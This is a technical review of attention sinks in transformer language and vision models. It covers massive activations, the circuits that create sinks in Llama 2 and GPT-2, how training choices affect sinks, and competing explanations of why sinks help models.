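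The appendix describes [SEP] as "omnipresent", meaning that it occurs in every text. This differs from being visible, which means that other positions in the same text can attend to it. In 2019, Clark and colleagues had similarly proposed that heads favour tokens that are reliably available. An explanation that covers both kinds of model might be that a sink must be visible wherever heads need it and easy to recognize in every text. The mask in a decoder leaves few tokens that meet the first condition, but all tokens in BERT meet it, so there the second condition must determine which tokens become sinks.

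One sentence is weak evidence for a general claim, but the 2019 measurements cover a thousand segments and agree with it. Su and colleagues report that in diffusion language models, which also let positions attend in both directions, sinks move during generation and removing them does only minor damage.

The BERT result weakens only the second part of Xiao and colleagues' explanation. The first part, about softmax, applies to both encoders and decoders. When Xiao and colleagues compared their sinks with similar ones in image models, which also have no fixed position at the start, they themselves wrote that softmax might play a more fundamental role.

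### The missing references

The appendix presents the [SEP] pattern as support for a new hypothesis, although Clark and colleagues had measured it four years earlier. The reference list includes neither their paper nor the one by Vig and Belinkov, who had explained GPT-2's null attention much as Xiao and colleagues explained sinks.

The paper cites a "similar observation" in earlier research on compressing models, including the 2023 paper by Bondarenko and colleagues. It also describes simultaneous work by Han and colleagues, whose theoretical study of why models fail on long texts led them to nearly the same attention pattern, in which the model attends to the beginning of the text and a recent window.

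In 2025, Barbero and colleagues connected the 2019 papers on BERT and GPT-2 with StreamingLLM. In August of that year, MIT Han Lab wrote that the phenomenon "wasn't entirely new" and cited Clark and colleagues' no-op interpretation, though not Vig and Belinkov. In 2023, StreamingLLM had introduced the name "attention sink", showed that removing the sink token can make a decoder fail, and found a use for the pattern.

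### Use in 2025 and 2026

According to MIT Han Lab, StreamingLLM became available in Hugging Face's Transformers library in December 2023 and in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, a program for running language models, in January 2024.

StreamingLLM's approach is now used mainly as part of other methods, several of which Su and colleagues describe. DuoAttention divides a model's heads into retrieval heads, which keep the full cache, and streaming heads, which keep only the sink and recent tokens. The model therefore uses less memory but can still access all earlier tokens. MInference processes long prompts up to ten times faster by skipping most pairs of tokens, but it always calculates attention to the sinks. Other methods store most keys and values at only two bits of precision and leave those of the sink tokens uncompressed. Video generators similarly keep the first frames of a clip.

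Most of these methods assume that the sinks are at the beginning of a text, but Su and colleagues point out that sinks can also arise later, depending on the input and the layer. Finding these later sinks during generation takes extra computation and can conflict with the optimized programs that calculate attention.

Since 2025, some developers have instead altered attention so that models need no ordinary token as a sink, and others have reduced the cache. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) estimate the memory saved in Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has a context window of a million tokens. In 69 of its 93 layers, a fixed-size memory replaces the growing cache. They estimate that the model needs a total of about 24 GiB at full context length, compared with about 2.5 TiB for an ordinary model of the same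 depth and width. The estimate depends on two dimensions that Moonshot has not published. Replacing the cache in 69 layers would alone reduce the total only about fourfold, and most of the remaining saving comes from compressed keys and values in the other 24 layers.

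## How models build a sink and which token they choose

To act as a sink, a token needs a key that scores high with almost every query. In Llama 2, that key comes from a few very large values that an early layer adds to the first token's vector in the residual stream. In GPT-2, partly different components produce the sink. Which token becomes the sink depends on the architecture and the training data.

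### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined individual coordinates of residual-stream vectors in decoders. In a middle layer of Llama-2-7B, the median coordinate had a size of 0.2, while the four largest had sizes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The researchers called such values "massive activations" and loosely defined them as values above 100 that are at least about 1,000 times the median. In this model, a ten-token text has about 40,000 coordinates at each layer, of which at most four were massive.

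In Llama-2-7B, massive activations always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. In Llama-2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, they occur only at the first token. Several other models, including Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, also have them at other punctuation marks and at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". They appear abruptly. In Llama-2-7B, the second layer produces them, and they stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32.

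Sun and colleagues then changed these massive activations in the layer where they first appear. Setting the four in Llama-2-7B to zero lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did not reduce accuracy. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 texts left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these values, but not on how they vary from text to text.

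Massive activations also coincide with sinks. In Llama-2-7B, attention concentrates on the two tokens with massive activations from the third layer onward, right after these activations appear. The attention scores for those two tokens are slightly positive, while most other scores are negative.

### From a large coordinate to a matching key

The length of the first token's vector does not by itself raise its scores, because Llama models rescale every vector before they compute queries, keys and values. This step, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ. Suppose coordinate *c* has a value λ that is far larger than the rest of the vector's *d* coordinates. The root mean square is then about |λ|/√*d*, and the result is

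$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) \approx \mathrm{sgn}(\lambda)\,\sqrt{d}\;\gamma_c\, e_c$$

where $e_c$ has a 1 in coordinate *c* and zeros elsewhere. As Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, point out, the token's vector collapses into a fixed direction. The size of λ cancels out.

For example, take a vector with one coordinate of 2,600 and 4,095 coordinates of 0.2. Its root mean square is about 41. Dividing by this, before the gain is applied, reduces the large coordinate to 64 and the others to 0.005. Without the large coordinate, the others would each have become 1. The head therefore receives almost nothing of what the token's vector contained before.

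The key is the key matrix times this vector, and the value is the value matrix times the same vector:

$$k \approx \pm\sqrt{d}\,\gamma_c\, W_K e_c, \qquad v \approx \pm\sqrt{d}\,\gamma_c\, W_V e_c$$

Each product picks out a single column of the matrix. A head can therefore have a sink with a small value if column *c* of its key matrix points in a direction that most queries share and column *c* of its value matrix has a small norm. Training can adjust these two columns with little effect on ordinary tokens, whose coordinate *c* is small.

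The formula also implies that the sink's value vector is nearly the same in every text. Sun and colleagues found this in Llama-2-7B, where the contributions from the two sink tokens were almost identical at every attending position and very similar across inputs. They describe the contribution as an implicit bias term.

Gu and colleagues confirmed in Llama-3-8B that a key's direction matters more than its length. The first token's residual-stream vector was much longer than those of other tokens, but its key and value were shorter. It still received high attention scores because its key formed a small angle with the queries. Li and colleagues compared heads in the third layer of Llama-2-7B and found that in those where the sink's key lined up with the main direction of the query matrix, almost every token's query gave the sink a positive score.

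### How Llama 2 marks the first token

Llama 2 has no position vectors in its input, so its layers must detect the first token in some other way. Li and colleagues traced the process in Llama-2-7B:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, while later tokens average the value vectors of several tokens. Averaging pulls vectors towards a common mean, so the first token's attention output stays unusually far from that mean.
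2. The output projection preserves this difference.
3. In the second layer's feed-forward network, neuron 7890 has exceptionally large input weights. It responds strongly to the first token's vector and hardly at all to later ones.
4. The neuron's output weights are close to zero except in a few coordinates, one of which is 2533. A massive activation appears there.
5. The next layer's normalization and key matrix turn that coordinate into the sink's key.

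They tested the first step by blocking the token at position 10 from attending to earlier tokens, and it became a new sink. Moving the token's attention output farther from the mean also made it a sink. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not, so the neuron is not simply detecting long vectors.

These interventions show what triggers the sink in a trained model, but not why training produced such a neuron. A sink also doesn't always form on the token with the least averaging. In Gu and colleagues' experiment with two random opening tokens, the sink moved to the second token.

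The account does explain why the first-token sink can disappear when a text consists of one token repeated many times. If the model does not add position vectors to its input, every value vector is the same, so their average is that same vector whatever the attention weights. Gu and colleagues proved that all positions then have identical residual-stream vectors. All positions get massive activations, and the attention spreads out. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 92% on ordinary text to 0% on repeated tokens in Llama-2-7B, and from 97% to 0% in Mistral-7B. In GPT-2 XL, which does add position vectors, it fell only from 77% to 62%.

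Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that in each model, one fixed coordinate of the feed-forward network's input controls whether the network produces massive activations. Each neuron in a Llama-style feed-forward network multiplies two quantities that depend on the input. When the controlling coordinate is extreme enough, both quantities grow in proportion to it, so the output grows with the square of that coordinate.

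A vector this large could easily distort the model's predictions, since the final layer computes them from the residual stream. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that Llama 2 largely avoids this because the vector points in directions that have little effect on the scores for the next word. Cancedda ranked directions in the residual stream by this effect and called the weakest 5% "dark". In Llama-2-13B, the fourth layer's feed-forward network adds a large, almost entirely dark vector at the BOS token. The last few layers replace it with a prediction of the text's first word.

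Removing the dark part of the residual stream at all positions sharply increased the model's loss. Swapping the dark parts of two texts, position by position, did not, although the swap disturbs every position except BOS, whose vector is the same in all texts. Removing the dark part at BOS alone also sharply increased the loss, so this part serves mainly to maintain the sink. Without it, the model often generated repetitive text, perhaps because heads that would otherwise be inactive were copying from earlier tokens.

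### The GPT-2 circuit

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in the smallest GPT-2 to the position vector that the model adds to the first token's embedding (the vector that represents the token itself).

GPT-2's queries and keys also include learned biases, $b_Q$ and $b_K$, which do not depend on the input. Apart from the division by √*d*, the score of position *j* for position *i* is therefore

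$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)\cdot(W_K x_j + b_K) = W_Q x_i \cdot W_K x_j + W_Q x_i \cdot b_K + b_Q \cdot W_K x_j + b_Q \cdot b_K$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every *j*, so softmax ignores them. The third term,

$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$$

depends on the token that receives attention but not on the token that attends. It raises or lowers position *j*'s score by the same amount for every query. A token with a very large Δ is a default target for the whole text.

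In most later layers, Δ is much larger at position one than anywhere else. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the position-one vector into one where coordinates 138, 378 and 447 are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. These massive activations fall on the coordinates that the query bias and key matrix together weight most heavily.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part of this circuit on 300 pieces of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. They measured the average attention to position one from the second half of each text, in layers 4 to 11. Uniform attention would give about .034.

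| Change to the model | Attention to position one |
| --- | --- |
| None | .563 |
| Query biases set to zero | .251 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | .017 |
| Processed signals for positions one and two swapped | .035 |
| Raw position vectors swapped at the same point | .557 |
| First token's own embedding set to zero | .561 |
| All position vectors removed | .099 |
| All feed-forward networks skipped | .283 |
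| Key weights for the three large coordinates set to zero | .367 |
| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | .563 |

Replacing the position vector eliminates GPT-2's sink, while erasing the token's own embedding changes almost nothing. The sink therefore depends on the position rather than the word there, as the 2019 measurements on Wikipedia sentences had suggested. The two swaps show that later layers respond to the signal after the feed-forward network has processed it, not to the raw position vector.

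The query bias explains only part of the sink. Without it, position one still gets about seven times its uniform share, and Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components must contribute. One candidate is the first term of the score, which would also favour position one for every query if the vectors $x_i$ had a large component in common. The test without feed-forward networks is hard to interpret because skipping all of them must have disrupted much else in the model.

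### Different components in other models

Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single circuit produces all sinks, because each part of the GPT-2 circuit is missing from some model that still has them. Many models have no query bias, and other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward networks or without position encoding. If so, leaving one component out of a new model may not prevent sinks, because training can build them from the remaining parts. A change to a trained model will remove sinks only if it targets the components that produce them in that model.

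This conclusion concerns the exact components. At a coarser level, GPT-2 and Llama 2 work alike. In both, an early feed-forward network writes huge values into a few coordinates, and later key matrices turn these into the sink's key. GPT-2 detects the first position from a position vector, while Llama 2 detects it from the lack of averaging, since the first token can attend only to itself. GPT-2's queries match the sink's key because of a query bias, and Llama 2's match it because they share a direction.

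Massive activations are not essential to sinks either. Guo and colleagues trained small models that had sinks without them. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, later found that the sink in Alibaba's Qwen3 sometimes formed before the abrupt jump in activations. They recorded the first layer at which at least half of the heads had a sink on position one. This was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for 40 others, but the jump came at layer 6 in both groups.

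Yang and Song looked for early signs of sinks in the singular values of the residual stream, which measure how the differences between tokens are spread over its directions. These values changed most clearly two to three layers before a sink formed. Altering them weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and strengthened them in GPT-OSS. A sink can therefore depend on the residual stream across the whole text as well as on one extreme coordinate.

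Sinks also develop at different times in different layers. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined saved training checkpoints of three models with about a billion active parameters and found no sink heads in the first two layers at any checkpoint. This fits the circuits in GPT-2 and Llama 2, where a feed-forward network must mark the token before heads in later layers can use the mark. But a first-layer head can still use BOS as a sink, because it can recognize BOS directly from its embedding. According to Barbero and colleagues, Gemma has a first-layer head that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to BOS.

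In Xu's models, sinks appeared first in the middle layers rather than simply spreading upward from the third. In OLMo 1B, the fifth layer got its first sink after about 10 billion training tokens, but the third layer had none until 264 billion. Induction heads had formed in OLMo by 23 billion tokens. The share of heads with a sink on the first token was still 7% at the 117-billion-token checkpoint, then jumped to 70% by the checkpoint at 264 billion. Induction heads evidently learned to copy long before most heads in the model had a sink.

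### Measuring the effect of training

For a model with *L* layers of *H* heads and a text of *T* tokens, the sink rate that Gu and colleagues use to compare models is, for position *k*,

$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}\alpha_{i,k}^{(l,h)} > \epsilon\right]$$

The inner sum averages the attention that position *k* receives from itself and all later positions. The indicator **1** counts the head if this average exceeds the threshold ε, usually 0.3. A sink rate of 90% means that 90% of heads have a sink at that position, not that the position receives 90% of the attention.

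Gu and colleagues found no principled way to choose the threshold, and the same threshold is stricter for longer texts. With 64 tokens, the length they used, uniform attention would give the first token an average weight of 0.07, so the threshold is about four times the uniform level. With 512 tokens, it is more than 20 times the uniform level, so sink rates are comparable only between texts of the same length.

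In the standard version of their own small models, trained on 5 billion tokens, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the final sink rate was 18%.

Sinks disappeared when the model trained repeatedly on a much smaller set of texts for the same number of steps. Overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training texts, did not explain this. Replacing the first token of every text with a random one raised the sink rate to 27%. A random token contains no information about the rest of the text, so the model loses nothing useful by using it as a sink.

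Weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, raised the sink rate from 15% without the penalty to 18% at the usual setting of 0.1 and 41% at 0.5. At 5.0, sinks vanished, but the model was also much worse at predicting text. Lower learning rates delayed and weakened sinks, even with longer training.

Changing how the model encodes position did not prevent sinks. The sink rate was 18% with the rotary encoding that Llama uses, 33% with learned position vectors like GPT-2's, and 20% with no position encoding. The causal mask alone therefore gives a model enough information to find the first token.

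Gu and colleagues also gave some models a learned key that belongs to no token, and the sink moved to that key. Models with sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to one, had almost no sinks.

### When the first token is always BOS

Barbero and colleagues used larger models, with about 120 million parameters, to test whether BOS is special. They trained the models on 30 billion tokens and tested them on texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, with and without BOS at the start. In some models, a token could attend to earlier documents in the same training text, while in others it could attend only within its own document and, where BOS always came first, to BOS.

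| Training | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without BOS | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across documents, BOS always first | 90.84% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| Across documents, BOS not fixed | 65.10% | 65.15% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| Within documents, BOS always first | 90.56% | 0.00% | 2.67 | 7.78 |
| Within documents, BOS before each document | 83.33% | 50.24% | 2.67 | 2.68 |
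| Within documents, no BOS | not reported | 28.23% | not reported | 2.67 |

A model trained with BOS always in first position came to depend on that token. When BOS was removed, the next token did not become the sink, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 (perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900). When BOS had no fixed position in training, the model used whatever token came first as the sink, and removing BOS had little effect.

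In GPT-2, erasing the first token's embedding left the sink intact. This is because GPT-2's training texts could begin with any word, so only the position reliably identified the first token. If BOS always comes first, its embedding is just as reliable, and nothing in training requires the model to learn another cue. Models trained with BOS before each document still had a sink rate of 50% when tested without it, probably because some of their training texts began in the middle of a document.

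These models had never processed a text without BOS, and its absence may have disrupted more than attention, so the high loss without BOS doesn't by itself measure the value of a sink. The bottom row also shows that a high sink rate is not necessary for good predictions at this scale, since the model with a rate of 28% predicted as well as those with rates above 80%.

### Sinks in other kinds of model

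A causal mask makes the first token an obvious candidate for the sink. BERT has no such mask, but [SEP] is easy to recognize because it has its own embedding.

Vision transformers have neither a causal mask nor a separator. They divide an image into small patches and treat each patch as a token. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of the patches in the image model DINOv2 had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These patches also stood out in attention maps and were mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch looks like its neighbours and adds little information. The long vectors emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training and only in the three largest model sizes.

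Darcet and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to test what information these vectors held. The long vectors held less information about their own patch than ordinary vectors did. A classifier identified the patch's position in 22.8% of cases from a long vector, compared with 41.7% from an ordinary one. But the long vectors held more information about the whole image. From a single long vector, a classifier named the type of aircraft in a photograph in 79.1% of cases, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model discards redundant patches and reuses their positions to store global information.

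When Darcet and colleagues gave a vision transformer extra learned tokens called registers, its image patches no longer had unusually long vectors. Sun and colleagues later found that one register in the largest model with registers had massive activations and drew most of the attention from [CLS] in the last layer. When they replaced every register's vector with its average over 10,000 images, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test, stayed at 87.0%, so the model did not need image-specific information in its registers for this task. Darcet and colleagues had found that a classifier could extract information about the image from patches with long vectors. The two findings are compatible because a classifier can extract information that the model does not use, and because Darcet and colleagues tested patches in a model without registers.

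The mechanism that creates these long vectors resembles the one in Llama 2. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that specific neurons create them, and that editing those neurons' activations can remove the long vectors from the patches without retraining.

In translation models, the decoder also attends to the source sentence, all of which is visible at every step. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) measured this attention in Meta's NLLB-200, using 1,000 English sentences and four African target languages. The marker at the end of the source sentence received 78% to 87% of the attention, ordinary words 9% to 17%, punctuation about 3%, and language tags 2% or less. Elsewhere, the paper attributes 40% to 45% to a language tag, which is incompatible with these measurements.

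Mutisya and Mugane suggest that the end marker is a default attention target when no source word is relevant. They did not measure value vectors or remove the marker, so this remains a hypothesis for NLLB-200. It fits the earlier finding by Kobayashi and colleagues that the end-of-sentence token in a German-to-English model often received large attention weights but had short vectors.

Diffusion language models start with placeholders and replace them with words over several steps. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes "moving sinks" that shift between steps. In the deepest layers of LLaDA-8B, placeholders and finished words can have separate sinks. Dream-7B's sinks depend more on position, but MMaDA-8B's often stay in place throughout.

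The sinks in diffusion language models are often placeholders or blank spaces, according to *One Token Is Enough*. In LLaDA, their value vectors had an average norm of 2.36, compared with 7.60 for other tokens. The paper also describes models trained with an extra token that could attend only to itself but was visible to all others. This token raised a half-billion-parameter model's score on ARC's easier science questions from 44.7% to 55.5% when placed at the start, and to 56.1% when placed at the end. Without a causal mask, the first position has no special advantage. Image generators can differ even more from decoders. In Stable Diffusion 3, the first token received the most attention less than 0.1% of the time, according to *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026).

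### What the chosen tokens have in common

Many sinks are tokens that occur in every input, such as BOS, [SEP] and the end marker in translation. Other sinks are not always available. No particular background patch is in every image, and a diffusion model replaces its placeholders as it generates text. These models need a suitable token whenever a head performs a no-op, but they can evidently use a different one from one input or step to the next.

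A sink token must also be easy to detect initially. Once an early layer has given it a massive activation, later heads can find it through a single coordinate. BOS or [SEP] can be identified from its embedding alone, and Llama 2's first token from the lack of averaging in its attention output. Detecting a redundant patch requires comparing it with its neighbours, which may be why DINOv2's high-norm vectors emerge much deeper in the network.

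The tokens that become sinks usually have little content to lose, as with background patches and periods. Gu and colleagues got more sinks when the first token was random. GPT-2 is an exception because its first token is often an ordinary word, and the huge coordinates largely drown out that word's content. Sun and colleagues suggest that early layers may first copy a token's meaning to other positions, but they did not test this. A token that starts with little content can also acquire some later, as DINOv2's background patches do.

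Even a token with all these properties may not become a sink. NLLB-200's source-language tag appears as reliably as the end marker and has its own embedding, but it receives very little attention. Sharma and Fard's BERT model for Java code likewise gave little attention to [SEP]. The properties narrow the candidates, and the mutual reinforcement that Guo and colleagues described may then amplify a small initial advantage.

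## Why a sink is useful to a model

Most models form sinks, even though they do so with different components, which suggests that sinks are useful. Researchers have proposed that a sink lets a head switch off, that it keeps the vectors at different positions from becoming too alike, and that it carries or organizes information. These explanations can all be true, since a head that switches off also stops mixing tokens. But they make different predictions about the sink's value vector and when sinks should form.

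### The apostrophe head

Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to BOS. In their example, BOS has the smallest value norm of all the tokens and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head changes the residual stream a lot after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere. They compare this behavior to an "if-else" statement.

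This is close to a textbook no-op, but it is a single head that the researchers already knew from earlier work. Unlike Guo and colleagues, who removed their resting head in Llama 2, they did not remove the head to test how the model would be affected. They also expect such switches to become less sharp eventually as texts get longer, because softmax cannot keep attention concentrated as the number of tokens grows.

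A head with a strong sink may not be safe to delete, even if such heads mostly do nothing. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* tests this in Qwen2.5-Omni, an Alibaba model for video, audio and text, by removing one head at a time. For two heads with similar sink scores (0.76 and 0.78), removing one improved performance on the two halves of a hallucination test by 0.88% and 0.48%, while removing the other lowered it by 3.43% and 0.48%.

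The paper concludes that a strong sink doesn't make a head redundant, and suggests that the sink's value vector must have some further function. The first claim follows but the second doesn't, because a head can be inactive at three quarters of positions and still have an important effect at the remaining quarter, as the apostrophe head presumably does.

The same researchers also set the largest coordinate of the sink's keys to zero, which almost eliminated attention to the sink. Accuracy on two video benchmarks fell from 65.8% to 61.3% and from 54.1% to 48.6%. The model evidently depends on its sinks, but all three accounts predict this. Without a sink, heads can't perform a no-op, tokens mix more, and anything the sink carried is lost.

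### Repeated averaging

The no-op account explains how a sink helps one head, but not why a model would leave so many heads inactive. Barbero and colleagues propose that too much attention is risky because attention averages vectors, and repeated averaging makes them alike. They call this "over-mixing".

Suppose two positions hold the numbers 0 and 8. A head adds their average, 4, to both, and the model then rescales the results so that the average stays at 4. The numbers become 2 and 6, so the gap between them has halved. After ten such layers, the gap is less than 0.01. If a sink with a value of zero takes 90% of the attention, the head adds only 0.4 to each number, and the gap shrinks by about 9% per layer. After ten layers, it is still 3.1.

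In rank collapse, the vectors at all positions approach their mean as a model gets deeper. In networks of attention layers without residual connections or nonlinear steps, the distance to the mean shrinks exponentially with depth. In representational collapse, the last two vectors of a text ending in a repeated token become almost identical as the text gets longer. Barbero and colleagues prove that rank collapse implies representational collapse. If the combined distance of all the vectors from the mean is at most Δ/2, each of the last two is also within Δ/2 of the mean, so they are within Δ of each other.

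To measure mixing, they ask how much the final vector at position *j* changes when the initial vector at position *i* changes slightly. For a model with *L* layers, they prove the bound

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\; \bar\alpha^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1},k_{L-2}} \cdots\; \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

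A path is a route that information can take from *i* to *j*, with one step per layer. At each layer, the information either stays at its position or moves to a later position that attends to it. The factor $\bar\alpha_{jk}$ is the attention from *j* to *k*, summed over the layer's heads, plus 1 if *j* and *k* are the same position, because the residual connection carries that position's existing information forward. The constant *C* limits how much any layer can amplify a change.

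If a sink takes 90% of the attention that would otherwise go to ordinary tokens, each attention step between two ordinary positions has a tenth of the weight it would otherwise have. A path with three such steps has a thousandth. Ordinary tokens also can't pass information to each other through the sink, since a causal mask stops BOS from attending to later tokens.

The bound has two weaknesses as an explanation. It is only an upper limit, so the true sensitivity may be far lower. The proof also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing an input word changes where a real model's heads attend.

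Unlike the no-op account, the limited-mixing account doesn't require the sink to have a small value vector. A head that adds the same large vector to every token moves no information between ordinary tokens. Fesser and colleagues point out that a perfectly shared update leaves the differences between the tokens' vectors unchanged. Small value vectors at sinks are therefore evidence for the no-op account in particular, because the mixing account is compatible with large ones too.

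### Tests of the mixing account

Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare, then changed "greatest" to "best", which kept the number of tokens the same, and measured how much the vectors at all positions changed in each layer. Without BOS at the start of the paragraph, the change spread much further and the attention maps became smoother. They also asked the model to add up lists of numbers. Without BOS, the final vectors were more similar to one another, and the difference grew with the length of the list.

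These results match the account's predictions, but removing BOS may do more than remove a sink. In the packing experiment, models trained with BOS always at the start predicted text very badly without it. If Gemma depends on BOS in the same way, some of the extra spread may arise because the model no longer works properly. The word-swap test also used only one passage and one pair of words.

A second prediction is that sinks should strengthen with longer training texts and larger models, because both add paths to the bound. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each and varied only the length of the training texts. The models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and sinks became much more common as the texts got longer. Validation losses stayed similar, so the lack of sinks did not seem to hurt the models trained on short texts.

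One test of how model size affects attention sinks used Meta's Llama 3.1 family and the first 64 tokens of 170 texts. A head counted as a sink only if it gave BOS more than 80% of its attention on average, a far stricter threshold than the usual 30%.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads with a strong sink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73.49% |
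| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78.29% |

The trend agrees with the prediction, but the no-op account could also explain it. The largest model has almost 16 times as many heads as the smallest. If its heads have narrower functions, each will act as a no-op at more positions.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) presents a more serious challenge to the result on text length. Its experiment varied which positions in a text counted towards the training loss. When only positions with a long preceding context counted, the share of heads with sinks fell sharply. When positions with a short context counted too, the share stayed stable, whatever the maximum length. The paper concludes that sinks mainly serve short-range prediction. The sink heads it studied mostly attended to nearby tokens when they weren't attending to the sink, and it suggests that the first token helps these heads ignore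 distant tokens.

Over-mixing should be worst in long contexts, so the over-mixing account predicts strong sinks in the models that lost them. These models may have lost their sinks because value vectors partly cancel when a head averages over many tokens, so mainly positions near the start of a text need a token with a small value vector. This would favour the no-op account, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The explanation also doesn't show why Barbero and colleagues found so few sinks in models trained only on short contexts of 128 tokens.

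### BERT's sinks on short texts

BERT makes the role of text length even less clear. Decoders trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, but Clark and colleagues found that BERT attends heavily to [SEP] in inputs of at most 128 tokens. Long training texts don't fully explain this, because Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on sequences of 128 tokens for 90% of the steps and 512 for the rest.

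Every BERT position can attend to all 128 tokens, while the causal mask limits a decoder position to about 64 on average. Mixing should therefore be stronger in BERT, though it is unclear whether a factor of two could matter so much. In practice, [SEP] passes little information between words because it attends almost entirely to separators. Bidirectional attention would otherwise let it read from one word and pass the result to another. BERT had to learn this isolation during training, whereas a causal mask automatically prevents BOS from reading later tokens.

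Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT on more than 20 times as much text as the small decoders processed, going through a corpus of 3.3 billion words about 40 times. Most sinks in OLMo 1B appeared only after more than 100 billion tokens, so decoders trained on short texts might also develop them with more training.

BERT's training task may also encourage sinks, because unmasked tokens are easier to preserve when heads add little to them. Rizwan and colleagues found that changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink. Their models had about a million parameters, so the result shows that the objective can matter, but not how much it matters in BERT.

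Barbero and colleagues also measured sinks differently, counting only those on the first token, so their short-text models could have had sinks on other tokens. Every BERT input also contains [SEP], a ready-made candidate for a sink.

A direct comparison would train encoders and decoders of the same size on the same text, with the same special tokens and number of training tokens, and vary the text length in both. If encoders developed sinks at 128 tokens and decoders still did not, text length alone could not explain the difference. Training each model on both objectives, where its attention mask allows it, would help separate the effect of the objective.

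Interventions on the existing BERT could separate the no-op account from the mixing account. Researchers could swap a word and measure how far the change spreads, first with [SEP] intact and then with attention to it blocked. They could also give [SEP] a constant value vector of ordinary length. This would hardly increase mixing between words at that layer, so the mixing account predicts little harm, while the no-op account predicts a lot. Fesser and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping values in image models, and their results support the no-op account for sinks with small values.

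### Sinks that carry or organize information

Clark and colleagues rejected the idea that [SEP] collects a summary of its segment for other heads to read, but several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that sinks carry information or organize the model's computation. These papers concern different tokens, which the causal mask treats differently.

A decoder's first token (BOS) can't summarize a text, because it can't attend to the tokens after it. *BOS Summary* lifts this restriction in one layer, letting BOS attend to the whole prompt, without retraining the model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for images and text, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 77.3% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 78.6%, while BOS received less attention. The BOS position can therefore carry information, but the weaker sink suggests that heads attend more to a token that carries none. In Qwen2.5-Omni and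 a similar model, a comparable change over many layers left the sink's outputs almost unchanged and raised accuracy by only 0.09 to 0.25 percentage points.

A sink that appears later in a text can attend to the tokens before it. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) describes a "catch, tag, release" mechanism. A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, the head adds the same vector to each of them as a tag, and later layers use the tag to distinguish the group from other tokens.

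They illustrate it with a two-layer decoder that must average the numbers after a separator. For the input "4, 9, [SEP], 2, 6", the answer is 4. The model works as follows:

1. Each number *x* has the vector (*x*, −1), and [SEP] has the vector (0, −*s*), where *s* is very large.
2. In the first layer, a token's score for another is the dot product of their vectors. The score of 2 or 6 for [SEP] is *s*, so both attend almost entirely to [SEP]. The mask prevents 4 and 9 from doing so.
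3. The head copies the second coordinate with its sign reversed. This adds about *s* to the second coordinate of 2 and 6, which is the tag. [SEP] attends to itself, and its own −*s* cancels out.
4. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all tokens with a tag and averages their first coordinates.

This head isn't a no-op, because its value vector at [SEP] is large. The tag contains nothing about the numbers, but it is informative because only some tokens receive it. A head that attends to BOS could do the same, since even a constant vector can signal to later layers that the head found no match at a given position.

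Zhang and colleagues state that this mechanism is necessary for simple tasks such as averaging, but they prove only that it works for a particular choice of weights. They also examined Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. In one head of layer 3, tokens attended to two different sinks, and the head's outputs formed two clusters, one for each sink. The same grouping was visible in layer 17, which shows that the tag persists but not that later layers use it.

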